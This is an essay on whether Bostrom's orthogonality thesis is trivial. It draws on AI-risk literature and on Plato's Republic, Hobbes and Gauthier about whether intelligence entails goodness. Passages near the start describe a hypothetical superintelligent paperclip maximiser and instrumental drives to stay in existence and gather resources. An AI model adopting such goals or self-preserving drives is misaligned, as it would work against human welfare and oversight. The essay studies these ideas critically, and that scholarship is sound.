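# Is the orthogonality thesis trivial? Intelligence, rationality and moral goodness

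## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and in what ways could it be trivial?

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about some outcome, such as a person, or perhaps a company or a machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, while asking what artificial minds far more capable than human ones might do. It has since become a standard premise in arguments that such minds could be dangerous. Some critics think it is false, while others think it is too obviously true to be worth stating. It also raises a question that goes back to Plato, whether a thoroughly intelligent person can be thoroughly bad.

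### The wording

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that more or less any final goal "could in principle be combined" with more or less any level of intelligence.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Picture a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, so that each point stands for a possible agent. The thesis is that nearly every point on the graph is available. (Goals do not really line up along a single axis, and neither perhaps does intelligence, as the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out. The picture is still a useful one.)

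The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it forecasts markets, designs factories and persuades people better than any human could. According to the thesis, it could have all these abilities and still care only about paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask the reader to imagine pleading with such a machine just before it turns her into paperclips. If it were about to kill her because of a mathematical error, she could save herself by pointing out the error. But the machine would give the value of her life no weight unless sparing her would eventually lead to more paperclips.

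A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Everything else it pursues is a means. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, uses an umbrella to show how means depend on ends. Someone has a reason to put it up if she wants to stay dry and it has no holes, but she loses that reason if she would rather get wet. The paperclip machine will go after steel and electricity only as long as they help to make paperclips. The thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom thinks we can infer quite a lot about an agent's means from its intelligence, since agents with very different final goals would mostly find it useful to stay in existence and to gather resources.

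Bostrom uses *intelligence* to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he more or less equates with instrumental rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more. He borrows an example from one of them, Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary concern for his own pains and pleasures, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest headache on Wednesday, although he suffers like anyone else when Tuesday arrives. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at arranging his life around the preference, which would make him intelligent in the sense the thesis needs.

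The Tuesday man also shows the difference between two terms common in this debate. *Instrumental rationality* is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. He shows this skill when he gets his painful operation booked for a Tuesday. *Substantive rationality* also covers which ends are worth having, and someone who calls him a fool for not minding Tuesday's pain is criticizing his ends.

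The words *in principle* make the thesis a claim about possibility. Bostrom explains in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing. So the fact that nobody knows how to build a paperclip maximiser is no objection to the thesis. That all the clever creatures we have met care about food and company is also a weak objection, because human minds, he suggests, form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. Within that space, even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours.

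The remaining qualification is *more or less*, which occurs twice and matters both times. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally and adds exceptions of his own, including a goal that needs five planets' worth of material to write down and a goal that takes the agent twenty years to consult. He sets such cases aside and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Müller and Cannon likewise take the qualification to allow for paradoxes of this kind but not for ethical limits. That seems right, because if "more or less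 any goal" could mean "any goal but the wicked ones", someone who believes that all intelligent beings are good could accept the thesis without changing their mind.

"Freely vary" is also ambiguous. Miller and colleagues ask whether almost every pairing of intelligence and goal must be possible in every environment or only in at least one. An agent surrounded by powerful rivals might do well to rewrite its own goals so that the others will trust it, and how it rewrites them would probably depend on how intelligent it is. They regard such cases as counterexamples to only the first reading. Armstrong avoids the issue by treating the thesis as a claim about which agents could exist, and he makes no claim about what happens to an agent's goals as it gets smarter.

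### Hume in thinner words

This resembles the view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. On his account, someone who believes that giving to charity is good will not give unless she also has a relevant desire.

Armstrong calls the thesis analogous to Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but narrower, because it uses "normatively thinner" concepts: intelligence in place of reason, and final goals in place of morality. A concept is normatively thick when applying it already expresses approval or criticism. For example, calling someone "unreasonable" criticises them, but we can call someone "good at finding checkmates" without judging whether chess is worthwhile. Armstrong would prefer an even thinner term than "intelligence", and says "efficiency" would be a better word for what he means.

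Bostrom means something narrower by "intelligence" than full rationality, so one can reject Hume's theory and still accept the thesis. Even if being fully rational requires not being cruel, a machine might plan superbly without being fully rational. The thesis also covers more kinds of minds than Hume's theory, which is about creatures with beliefs and desires. Bostrom wants to include possible minds so alien that they have nothing much like either. He says that Hume's theory would support the thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it.

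Three positions in moral philosophy bear on whether that is so, and their names are easy to mix up.

- *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist will say that slavery was wrong even in societies where everybody accepted it.
- *Moral rationalism* is the view that anyone who acts wrongly thereby goes against reason. A rationalist will say that a shopkeeper who cheats a blind customer is being unreasonable as well as unkind, however much money he makes.
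- *Motivational internalism* is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. If someone claims to think that she ought to return a lost wallet, and feels no pull whatever towards returning it, an internalist will conclude that she does not really think so.

None of these contradicts the thesis by itself. A realist can believe in moral truths and also believe that a clever machine might know them and not care. A rationalist can call the paperclip machine irrational, and Bostrom, who was only talking about its planning, can let that pass. The trouble comes from a combination: there are moral truths, enough intelligence would reveal them, and whoever grasps them is moved by them. In that case any sufficiently intelligent agent would feel some pull towards the good. (Some pull need not be a winning pull, and Bostrom thinks that the thesis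 could survive even this.)

### Four ways to call it trivial

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused", according to *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a reply to her on the forum LessWrong. Critics who call the thesis trivial may mean that it is true by definition, that it is obvious, that nothing follows from it, or that philosophers were asking the question long before Bostrom. Answering one of these objections usually doesn't answer the others.

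One charge against the thesis is that it is true by definition. If intelligence is just skill at reaching whatever goals one has, then it is compatible with any goal. Armstrong concedes the point for a machine that consists of a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) written in by its programmers, plus some machinery for finding the action with the best expected score. The thesis is "trivially true" of such a machine, because the programmers could replace one formula with another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the worry to all of classical decision theory, which treats what an agent knows and what it values as independent variables from the outset.

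*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) recounts an exchange that deepens the suspicion that the thesis is trivial. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine, if it was so intelligent, could not realize that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier aim turns up". This use of the word "goal" is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that no agent can count as having reasoned its way from one final goal to a worthier one.

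But definitions alone can't establish the whole thesis. The definitions of height and weight don't mention each other, yet no living adult is two metres tall and weighs five kilograms. Similarly, defining intelligence without mentioning goals leaves open whether every combination of the two could exist. Armstrong notes that neural networks and human beings have no separate formula for their goals that someone could swap, and he argues for those cases separately. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the claim as "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". It says that the claim would be weakened if an agent had special difficulty continuing to pursue its goal whenever that goal was something other than being nice to all sapient life. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* asserts roughly the kind of connection that the definitions leave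 open, that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of evolved organisms without being true of every possible agent.

The thesis could also be trivial in the sense of being obvious, which is different from being true by definition. Many theorems follow from definitions without being obvious, and it is obvious, though not true by definition, that some dogs weigh more than some children. Armstrong acknowledges that a moral anti-realist, who denies that any moral claims are true independently of what people think or want, might find the thesis too obvious to need defending. He also has an argument that makes denying the thesis look implausible. Anyone who denies it must hold that there is some goal no efficient real-world agent could have, so that even a society desperate to build such an agent, with a million years and enormous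 resources, would be bound to fail.

Armstrong says he wrote the paper anyway because the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally is surprisingly common. He described an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, as mainly for philosophers and as a challenge to the instinct that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality. The draft also shows how much the thesis's obviousness depends on vocabulary. "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous if "rational beings" is replaced with "superefficient algorithms" and "follow the same morality" with "accomplish the same task". Armstrong takes this as a point in his favour, though someone who thinks that being rational involves more than being efficient could reply that the substitution changes the claim.

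The most common complaint in recent discussion is that the thesis is too weak to support any further conclusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the claim of mere possibility "the trivially defensible position" and objects that people defend it, then argue as though they had shown unfriendly AI to be likely. Anton Geraschenko (2016) similarly worried that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when its proponents defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they draw conclusions from it, and that they may not notice the switch. A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* adds that one can accept the thesis and assign any probability from 0 to 1 to an AI having bad goals.

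Müller and Cannon reach a similar verdict with a more careful argument. They examine an argument with two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They grant both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise involves *general* intelligence, which is human ability and then more of it, while the second, the orthogonality thesis, is true of *instrumental* intelligence. An agent with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds, as humans do. Because the premises concern different kinds of intelligence, they can't be combined, and the thesis is irrelevant to the conclusion people wanted to draw from it.

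Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can reflect on whether paperclips are the best goal, but it needs some standard to judge by, and its standard is the number of paperclips. This is a decent reply if the machine has a single fixed standard. But Müller and Cannon were asking whether a generally intelligent agent must have one, so the worry about definitions returns.

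Even a weak claim can block an inference, though. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis only to say that being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or have any other particular final goal. Armstrong likewise says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning. So the complaint that the thesis is weak is fair against anyone who tries to get a probability out of it, but not against someone who only wants to block the inference from "very intelligent" to "therefore good".

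Finally, a philosopher might complain that the thesis only renames an old problem, replacing "reason" with "intelligence" and "man" with "machine". Philosophers have argued for well over two thousand years about whether reason requires goodness. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus maintains that injustice is the intelligent choice. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* describes this kind of position as the immoralist challenge, and traces part of its motive to doubts about whether the gods could be relied on to reward the just and punish the unjust. Without the gods, the question is whether intelligence alone would lead a person to be just, which is close to Bostrom's question. But anyone who makes this complaint should account for the thinner meaning of the new words, since skill at planning might be independent of goodness even if reason is not.

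But a question can be old without being trivial, and the complaint that the thesis restates an old question conflicts with the complaint that it is true by definition. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other. Christine Korsgaard, as Sharadin recounts, has argued that a commitment to morality is part of being an agent at all. If the thesis restates the old question, these philosophers are among its opponents, and it is hard to call a claim obvious when people like them have written books against it. Clever people do sometimes deny obvious things, but a dispute over something obvious is unlikely to last twenty-four centuries. If the thesis is instead true by definition, Gewirth and Korsgaard must have been disputing something else, so the thesis does not restate the old question.

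## How does Plato's Republic answer whether it is ever reasonable to be bad?

Plato wrote the *Republic* around 375 BC as a conversation, led by his teacher Socrates, about whether a just person lives better than an unjust one. Justice here covers ordinary decencies such as keeping promises, paying debts and leaving other people's property alone. The speakers assume that a reasonable person wants to live well, so when they ask whether it is ever reasonable to be bad, they are asking roughly whether an intelligent person who wanted a good life for herself would choose to be unjust.

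### Thrasymachus's claim

Thrasymachus, a professional teacher of public speaking, thinks it can be reasonable to be bad. He says that justice is the advantage of the stronger. Whoever governs a city, whether a tyrant, the rich or the mass of the poor, makes laws that suit the government and tells everybody else it is just to obey them. In his view, an honest man therefore spends his life working for other people's benefit. He pays more tax than a dishonest neighbour with the same property, and does worse whenever the two go into business together.

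The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two assumptions behind this. One is that a person's advantage consists of wealth, power and the pleasures they bring. The other is that these are limited, so one person can have more only if somebody else has less. If both are true, it is hard to see why a clear-headed person would hold back from taking more at others' expense.

Socrates asks Thrasymachus whether he means that justice is a vice. Thrasymachus answers that it is "a most noble simplicity", and that injustice is "goodness of judgement" (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). He has in mind people who can subdue whole cities. He says that snatching purses is profitable too if nobody notices, but hardly worth mentioning.

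This answer startles Socrates. Others had said that injustice pays but is shameful, and he could have used that admission of shame to argue against them. Thrasymachus says that injustice is wise, so Socrates has to show that it is stupid.

Thrasymachus insists that a ruler in the strict sense never makes a mistake about his own advantage, because ruling is a craft, and a doctor who makes a mistake is not practising medicine at that moment. Socrates uses this comparison against him, replying that doctors aim at their patients' health, so real rulers must aim at the good of their subjects. Thrasymachus finds this childish and points out that shepherds do not fatten sheep for the sheep's own good.

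### Three replies in Book I

Socrates then turns to the claim that injustice is intelligent. His first argument depends on the Greek verb *pleonektein*, to outdo others or get more than they have. He gets Thrasymachus to agree that a just man wants to outdo only unjust people, whereas an unjust man wants to outdo everybody. A musician tuning a lyre does not try to tighten the strings further than another musician would, because both want the same correct pitch, but someone with no ear for music might. Similarly, a doctor prescribing a diet does not try to outdo other doctors. So experts try to outdo only the ignorant, while the ignorant try to outdo everyone. The just man therefore resembles the expert, and the unjust man resembles the ignorant. Since each man has the qualities of those he resembles, Socrates concludes that justice is wisdom. Thrasymachus concedes all this slowly and blushes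 at the end.

Thrasymachus should have held out. Shorey, in a note to Plato's text, accepts the conclusion but calls the argument "a verbal fallacy". The verb changes its meaning halfway through, from taking more than a rival to overshooting the correct point. A skilled forger doesn't overshoot either, since he copies the signature exactly, as any other skilled forger would, but he still ends up with his victim's money. And resembling a wise person in one respect doesn't make anyone wise. The argument still raises a worthwhile doubt about Thrasymachus's second assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one musician's playing in tune doesn't put another out of tune, so at least some good things are not in fixed supply.

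Socrates has a better argument about a band of thieves. If the thieves rob and betray one another, they cannot rob anyone else. Injustice causes hatred and division, so any gang, army or city that gets things done must have some justice among its members. Socrates then claims that injustice also sets a single person at odds with himself, so a completely unjust man could not act effectively at all.

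The part about the gang is true, and it is an argument from instrumental rationality, since it treats some justice as a means to getting what one wants. But it only supports justice towards one's accomplices. Shorey's notes to Plato cite John Locke's remark that thieves keep such rules as "rules of convenience within their own communities". Thieves can be scrupulously fair when they divide what they have stolen. The step from the gang to a single person is weaker. A gang falls apart when its members cheat each other, but a man who cheats his customers is not cheating himself, and the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought it absurd to say that a man wrongs himself. Socrates needs an account of what inside a person's soul could be at war, and he does not yet have one.

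Socrates' last argument in Book I is about functions. The function of a thing is what it alone can do, or what it does best. Only eyes can see, and a pruning knife trims vines better than a dagger does. Each such thing also has a virtue, the quality that lets it do its work well, as sharpness does for the knife. The soul's function is to deliberate, to manage and, more generally, to live, and its virtue is justice. So a just soul will live well, and whoever lives well is happy.

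The premise that justice is the soul's virtue comes from the argument about outdoing, so it is no stronger than that argument. Thrasymachus could say that the quality a soul needs to manage and deliberate is cunning. "Live well" is also ambiguous, in Greek as in English, because it can mean behaving well or having a good time. The argument starts with something like the first meaning and ends with the second. Socrates is not satisfied either. He compares himself to a glutton who snatches at every dish, and says he can hardly know whether justice makes people happy before he has found out what justice is.

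### Glaucon's challenge

Thrasymachus gives up, but Plato's brother Glaucon thinks he gave up too early. At the start of Book II, Glaucon restates the case for injustice. He says he doesn't believe it but has never heard anyone refute it properly.

Glaucon begins by sorting good things into three kinds: those we want for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures; those we want only for their results, such as exercise, medical treatment and money-making; and those we want for both reasons, such as sight, health and understanding. Socrates puts justice in the third kind, but Glaucon says most people put it in the second, as a nuisance they accept for its results.

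Glaucon then explains on their behalf where justice comes from. Wronging others is pleasant, but being wronged is so horrible that it outweighs the pleasure. People who can't be sure of wronging others without being wronged themselves therefore agree not to wrong one another. Justice is a compromise between the best life, doing wrong without being punished, and the worst, suffering wrong without being able to retaliate.

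To show that people keep this agreement unwillingly, Glaucon tells a story about an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia. The ancestor, a shepherd, climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He later discovers that turning the ring's setting inwards makes him invisible. He arranges to go to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, and with her help kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one given to a just man and the other to an unjust man. It seems, he says, that nobody is so incorruptible that he would still refrain from taking other people's goods.

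As a prediction, this proves little, because if everyone would steal with the ring on, we might all be weak rather than reasonable. But Glaucon adds that people believe injustice is more profitable and that, according to those who praise it, they are correct. He says that everyone who knew a man had the ring and did not use it would think him a great fool, though they would praise him to one another's faces for fear of being robbed themselves.

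Glaucon thinks the fairest test is to compare two complete lives. His unjust man works like a first-rate pilot or doctor, who can tell what is possible from what is not and recovers when he slips. He commits the greatest crimes while enjoying a perfect reputation for justice. He speaks persuasively, has friends and money, uses force when he needs to, and can afford splendid sacrifices to the gods. The just man has nothing except his justice, and everyone believes he is a criminal. People will whip and rack him, burn out his eyes and finally crucify him. Glaucon asks which of the two is happier. His brother Adeimantus adds that fathers and poets have praised justice only for its rewards, and he asks Socrates to say what justice does to the soul that has it, even if no god or man ever knows it is there.

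Glaucon's challenge is far better than Thrasymachus's, because it removes every ordinary reason for thinking that honesty is the best policy. It also supposes a man with the greatest practical skill and thoroughly bad aims. Socrates had just argued in Book I that complete injustice makes effective action impossible, yet he doesn't object that such a man is impossible. He only remarks how vigorously Glaucon has polished his two figures, as if for a sculpture competition.

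### Plato's argument

Socrates has to say what justice is before he can say whether it benefits the just person. He suggests looking for it first in a city, where it should be easier to see, just as large letters are easier to read than small ones. He finds that a city is just when its rulers, soldiers and producers each do their own work, and then looks for the same arrangement in a single person. The argument that follows runs from Book IV to Book IX of the *Republic*, and we can set it out in eight steps.

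1. Nothing can act in opposite ways at the same time, with the same part of itself and towards the same object.
2. A thirsty man may want a drink and at the same time hold himself back from it. So his soul has at least two parts: appetite, which wants the drink, and reason, which works out what is good for him.
3. Anger belongs to neither, so there is a third part, spirit.
4. Only reason can know what is good for each part and for the whole person. So reason ought to rule, with spirit as its ally and appetite consenting.
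5. A person is just when each part does its own work under the rule of reason, and unjust when the parts are at war.
6. This order is to the soul what health is to the body.
7. Life is not worth living with a ruined body, even with all the food, money and power in the world, and it is still less worth living with a ruined soul.
8. The tyrant, the most unjust man, has the most thoroughly ruined soul.

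Socrates concludes that the just person is happier than the unjust one, whatever anybody thinks of either.

The third step rests on an anecdote. A man called Leontius, walking up to Athens from its port, noticed some corpses lying by the executioner. He wanted to look and was disgusted at himself for wanting to. He covered his face for a while, then ran up to the bodies, opened his eyes wide and furiously told them to take their fill. His anger supported his better judgement and opposed his desire, so anger can't be the same thing as desire. Glaucon adds that it can't be reason either, since small children are full of rage long before they can reason.

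Plato means more by "reason" than a capacity to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that the rational part of the soul has desires of its own. It wants the truth, and it wants what is really good for the person, which may not be what she currently believes to be good. In a greedy man, reason still calculates, but in the service of money. The encyclopedia observes that for Plato, injustice consists in using reason this way, as a tool for the other parts of the soul. On this account, Thrasymachus is an example of the injustice he praises, because he argues cleverly but does it to win and to collect his fee.

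So the argument does not obviously conflict with Bostrom's thesis. Plato can agree that a man whose ends come from greed may have plenty of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and later in the dialogue Socrates speaks of people who are bad but clever. But Plato denies that reason rules in such a man, and here he is talking about substantive rationality.

The exception is the account of the tyrant, because Socrates also says that the tyrant fails to get what he wants. In Books VIII and IX, Socrates describes how a soul can decay in stages. It lives first for honour, then for money, then indulges every desire equally, and finally is ruled by a single lawless passion. A man ruled by such a passion spends his income on feasts and mistresses, and then borrows. He steals from his parents and beats them if they resist, and after that he breaks into houses and robs temples. His desires grow faster than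 he can satisfy them, so he is always poor. Socrates concludes in Book IX that a soul in this state will "least of all do what it wishes". This relies on the view, which Plato argues for elsewhere, that everybody really desires the good.

The tyrannical man is even worse off if he comes to power. Socrates asks us to imagine that a god picks up a rich man with his family and fifty slaves and sets them down in a wilderness. At home the man did not fear his slaves, because the whole city would have defended him. Now he has to flatter them, make them promises and free some of them against his will. A tyrant always lives like this, among people who have good reason to kill him. He has no friends, because he only knows how to be a master or a flatterer.

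This is a convincing portrait of some tyrants, but not of Glaucon's unjust man, who has the judgement of an expert pilot. Socrates compares the tyrannical man to someone drunk, lustful or mad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the *Republic* adds that Socrates compares the best kind of soul with the worst, which leaves the cases in between undecided unless the comparison yields some lesson about every kind of injustice. One possible lesson is that anyone whose wants have no limit and depend on luck will be frustrated. This counts against greed in general, but not against an accountant who embezzles exactly enough for a comfortable retirement and then stops. Plato describes a similar person in Book VIII. The money-loving man keeps his other appetites under firm control, has a good name in business, and shows his dishonesty only when he can get away with it, for instance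 as guardian to an orphan. Socrates says that such a man is divided against himself, but not that he is wretched.

Book IX offers two further proofs, both about pleasure. The first is that lovers of wisdom, of honour and of money each prefer their own pleasures, but only the lover of wisdom has tried all three kinds and can judge between them. The second is that most bodily pleasure is just relief from pain, whereas the pleasure of understanding is real. *Pleasure and the Divided Soul in Plato's Republic Book 9* points out that Socrates calls this second proof the "greatest and most decisive". Socrates even calculates that a philosophical king lives 729 times more pleasantly than a tyrant. Teaching notes from the University of Vermont, *Norman O. Dahl, 'Plato's Defense of Justice'*, suggest doubting both whether philosophers are the best judges and whether pleasure is what Plato says it is.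 On the first point, a philosopher who has tasted wine has not necessarily enjoyed it as a drinker does.

Even if every step of the argument succeeds, it follows only that injustice is a mistake for anyone who wants to live well. Thrasymachus wants to live well, so he would have to concede. Someone who wanted injustice for its own sake, and did not mind being miserable, could accept the whole argument and still act unjustly. Plato and Thrasymachus share a final goal and disagree about how to reach it or what it consists of, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about agents whose final goals may be nothing like theirs.

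### Sachs's objection

David Sachs argued in *A Fallacy in Plato's Republic* (1963) that even Thrasymachus need not give in, because Plato has changed the subject. Thrasymachus and Glaucon asked about people who do or do not steal, cheat and murder, but Socrates answered with an account of people whose souls are in good order. Sachs calls the two kinds of justice "vulgar" and "Platonic". The blog post *Fallacy or Enthymeme?* (2005) uses the clearer names "ordinary justice" and "internal justice". If a well-ordered soul makes people happy, it doesn't follow that honesty does, unless the two go together.

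Plato noticed the gap. In Book IV Socrates proposes to check his definition against "commonplace and vulgar tests". He asks whether a man with a well-ordered soul would embezzle a deposit of gold, rob temples, betray his friends, break oaths, commit adultery or neglect his parents. Glaucon says that he would be the last person to do so, and Socrates adds that the reason is the order in his soul. But neither man gives an argument in this passage. Sachs thought that none was available, because wisdom, courage and self-control, as Plato describes them, seem compatible with a good deal of wrongdoing. *a community of parts* (2023) quotes him saying he is tempted to conclude that Plato has shown at most that a Platonically just man could not commit crimes "in a foolish, unintelligent, cowardly, or uncontrolled way".

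Glaucon's unjust man is neither foolish nor uncontrolled, so if Sachs is right, the most accomplished criminal might have the best-ordered soul in Plato's sense.

Plato needs to prove that everyone with internal justice also has ordinary justice, which includes positive duties, such as looking after one's parents, as well as not stealing. *Minding the Gap* (2005), another post from the same blog, says he must also prove the converse, that everyone with ordinary justice has internal justice. That is more than he needs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article argues, because he doesn't have to claim that every law-abiding person has a harmonious soul. A timid man, for example, may obey the law out of fear.

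A natural defense of this claim is that people do wrong because they want too much. A man with moderate appetites has no use for the gold, so he will not embezzle it. This is plausible for theft and adultery, but the encyclopedia article calls it a bold empirical hypothesis and says it would take an army of psychologists to test. Obvious possible exceptions are people who have done terrible things for a cause while living on very little and keeping perfect control of themselves. Plato would reply that they were wrong about what is good, and that reason was therefore not ruling in them. That reply may be fair, but it makes knowing what is good part of inner order, and this knowledge is then what keeps people honest.

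Other defenders of Plato accept this and look to Books V to VII, where he says that only philosophers have full knowledge of the good. On one reading, goodness is a kind of harmony, and a philosopher who understands it will want to create harmony in the world as well as in himself. But Socrates says seven times that philosophers in his ideal city will have to be compelled to govern. It is odd that they would need a law to make them do this if knowing the good made them eager to help other people.

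The encyclopedia article instead draws on Books II and III, which discuss the education of the young. Plato thinks that children who grow up with the right stories and music will come to love what is fine and hate what is shameful before they are old enough to understand why. If nobody acquires a well-ordered soul without such an upbringing, then everybody who has one can be relied on to behave decently. This may be the best account of why Plato felt no need to argue for this. But it gives little support to the hope that reason alone would make people good, because it attributes good behaviour to the stories and music. A child with the same ability who grew up among thieves might have learned to admire other things.

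Penner's *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by 'Justice'* instead denies that there is any fallacy to repair. It compares justice to epilepsy, which some early Greeks thought was possession by a spirit. A parent who sent for help when a child had a seizure wanted help with whatever the disease really was, so a doctor who talked about the brain would not have been changing the subject. Likewise, Thrasymachus meant to talk about whatever justice really is. If justice is an order in the soul, then he was talking about that order, even though the idea would never have occurred to him.

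Penner is right that two people can disagree about one thing while conceiving of it differently. But doctors could show that a brain disorder causes the fits that worried the parents, and Plato would still have to show that inner order accounts for the honest dealing Glaucon asked about. Sachs said this connection was missing, and Penner himself grants that Plato owes us at least a preliminary case. Penner also thinks that justice, for Plato, is a self-interested condition, not a moral one, so Glaucon might well doubt that his question had been answered.

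### Can self-interest do the job?

Perhaps Thrasymachus has simply miscalculated the gains from injustice, and Plato didn't need to appeal to the soul to answer him. Thomas Hobbes makes this kind of argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a "Foole" who says in his heart that there is no justice, and that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes focuses on the case where the other side has already kept its part, so the Foole can take the gain without keeping his.

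Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies where no common power keeps the peace. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can stay among them only as long as they fail to notice this about him, and he can't reasonably count on their mistake. He may get away with it, just as a man may bet his house on a horse and win, but winning doesn't make the bet sensible. Hobbes is making Socrates' argument about the band of thieves, without the doubtful step from the gang to the individual soul.

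The weak point is the claim that nobody can count on other people's mistakes, since sometimes one can. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to improve on Hobbes by asking which disposition benefits a person, rather than which action benefits him on a given occasion. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks an agreement whenever he would gain by it. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. Gauthier supposes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Constrained maximisers do well because other people let them into beneficial arrangements.

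A small example shows how this works. Two people have made an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3, and if both break it, each gets 1. Someone who breaks it while the other keeps it gets 4, and the victim gets nothing. Suppose that other people are all reliable, but that they detect a cheat with probability *q* and then refuse to cooperate with him. The cheat gets 1 when they detect him and 4 when they do not, so on average he gets

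*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*.

A reliable person gets 3, so the cheat does worse only when 4 − 3*q* is less than 3, or when *q* is greater than 1/3. If others see through him half the time, he averages 2.5 and would have done better to be honest. If they see through him one time in five, he averages 3.4, so Thrasymachus is right that he does better by being unjust.

This is a real achievement because it shows, without any theory of the soul, that someone who cares only about herself can have good reason to become a person who keeps her word. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If an undetected cheat gets 10 instead of 4, detection has to succeed more than seven times in nine for honesty to be the better choice. If the prize is 100, it has to succeed about 98 per cent of the time. Large prizes matter here because Thrasymachus said that petty theft was not worth discussing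 and that he was thinking of people who take over cities.

Whether a person does better by being honest also depends on how many other people are honest. Suppose that only a fraction *r* of the population is honest, that honest people always recognise one another, and that an honest person who fails to spot a cheat gets nothing. Then a person does better by being honest only if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + 2*r*). This threshold is 1/3 when everyone else is honest, as before, 1/2 when half of them are, and 5/6 when one in ten is.

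Gauthier and Derek Parfit also disagreed about what Gauthier's argument proves when it does succeed. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit argued that it might be rational to become someone who always carries out threats, since others would then give way, but if someone refuses, carrying out the threat may be pointless and ruinous. Similarly, it might be in one's interest to be trustworthy but against one's interest to keep one's word when cheating is safe. Hume's "sensible knave", who is honest except on such occasions, would agree with Parfit.

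With the ring of Gyges, *q* is 0 and the cheat gets 4 every time, so Gauthier's argument gives no reason to be honest. It also gives no reason to deal fairly with those who have nothing to offer in return, and Gauthier accepts that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality of this kind. Glaucon had already described justice similarly, as an agreement among people who are not strong enough to do wrong safely, and said that a man who was strong enough would be mad to make such an agreement.

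## Did ancient philosophers already separate cleverness from goodness?

Glaucon's unjust man has the judgement of an expert pilot and uses it to commit crimes. Plato and Aristotle could both allow that such a man might exist, since they thought that wisdom makes people good but that skill at getting what one wants does not. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle calls the first *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and the second *deinotes*, or cleverness. So whether Bostrom was repeating them depends on whether he meant wisdom or cleverness by "intelligence".

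### Skills that work both ways

Early in the *Republic*, Polemarchus says that justice means helping one's friends and harming one's enemies. Socrates treats this as a claim about a skill, like medicine, and asks what the skill is for. Polemarchus ends up saying that a just man is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates then points out that whoever is best at preventing a disease is also best at causing it, and that the best guard of a camp is also best at stealing the enemy's plans. By the same reasoning, a man who is good at keeping money is also good at stealing it, so the just man turns out to be a thief.

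Not every skill works like this. A miser may be good at guarding his own gold but hopeless at stealing anyone else's. But a doctor knows what would kill her patient, and nothing in her medical knowledge stops her from using it to kill him. If justice were a skill like medicine, a just man would be equally able to deal honestly and to cheat, and we couldn't tell from his being just which he would do.

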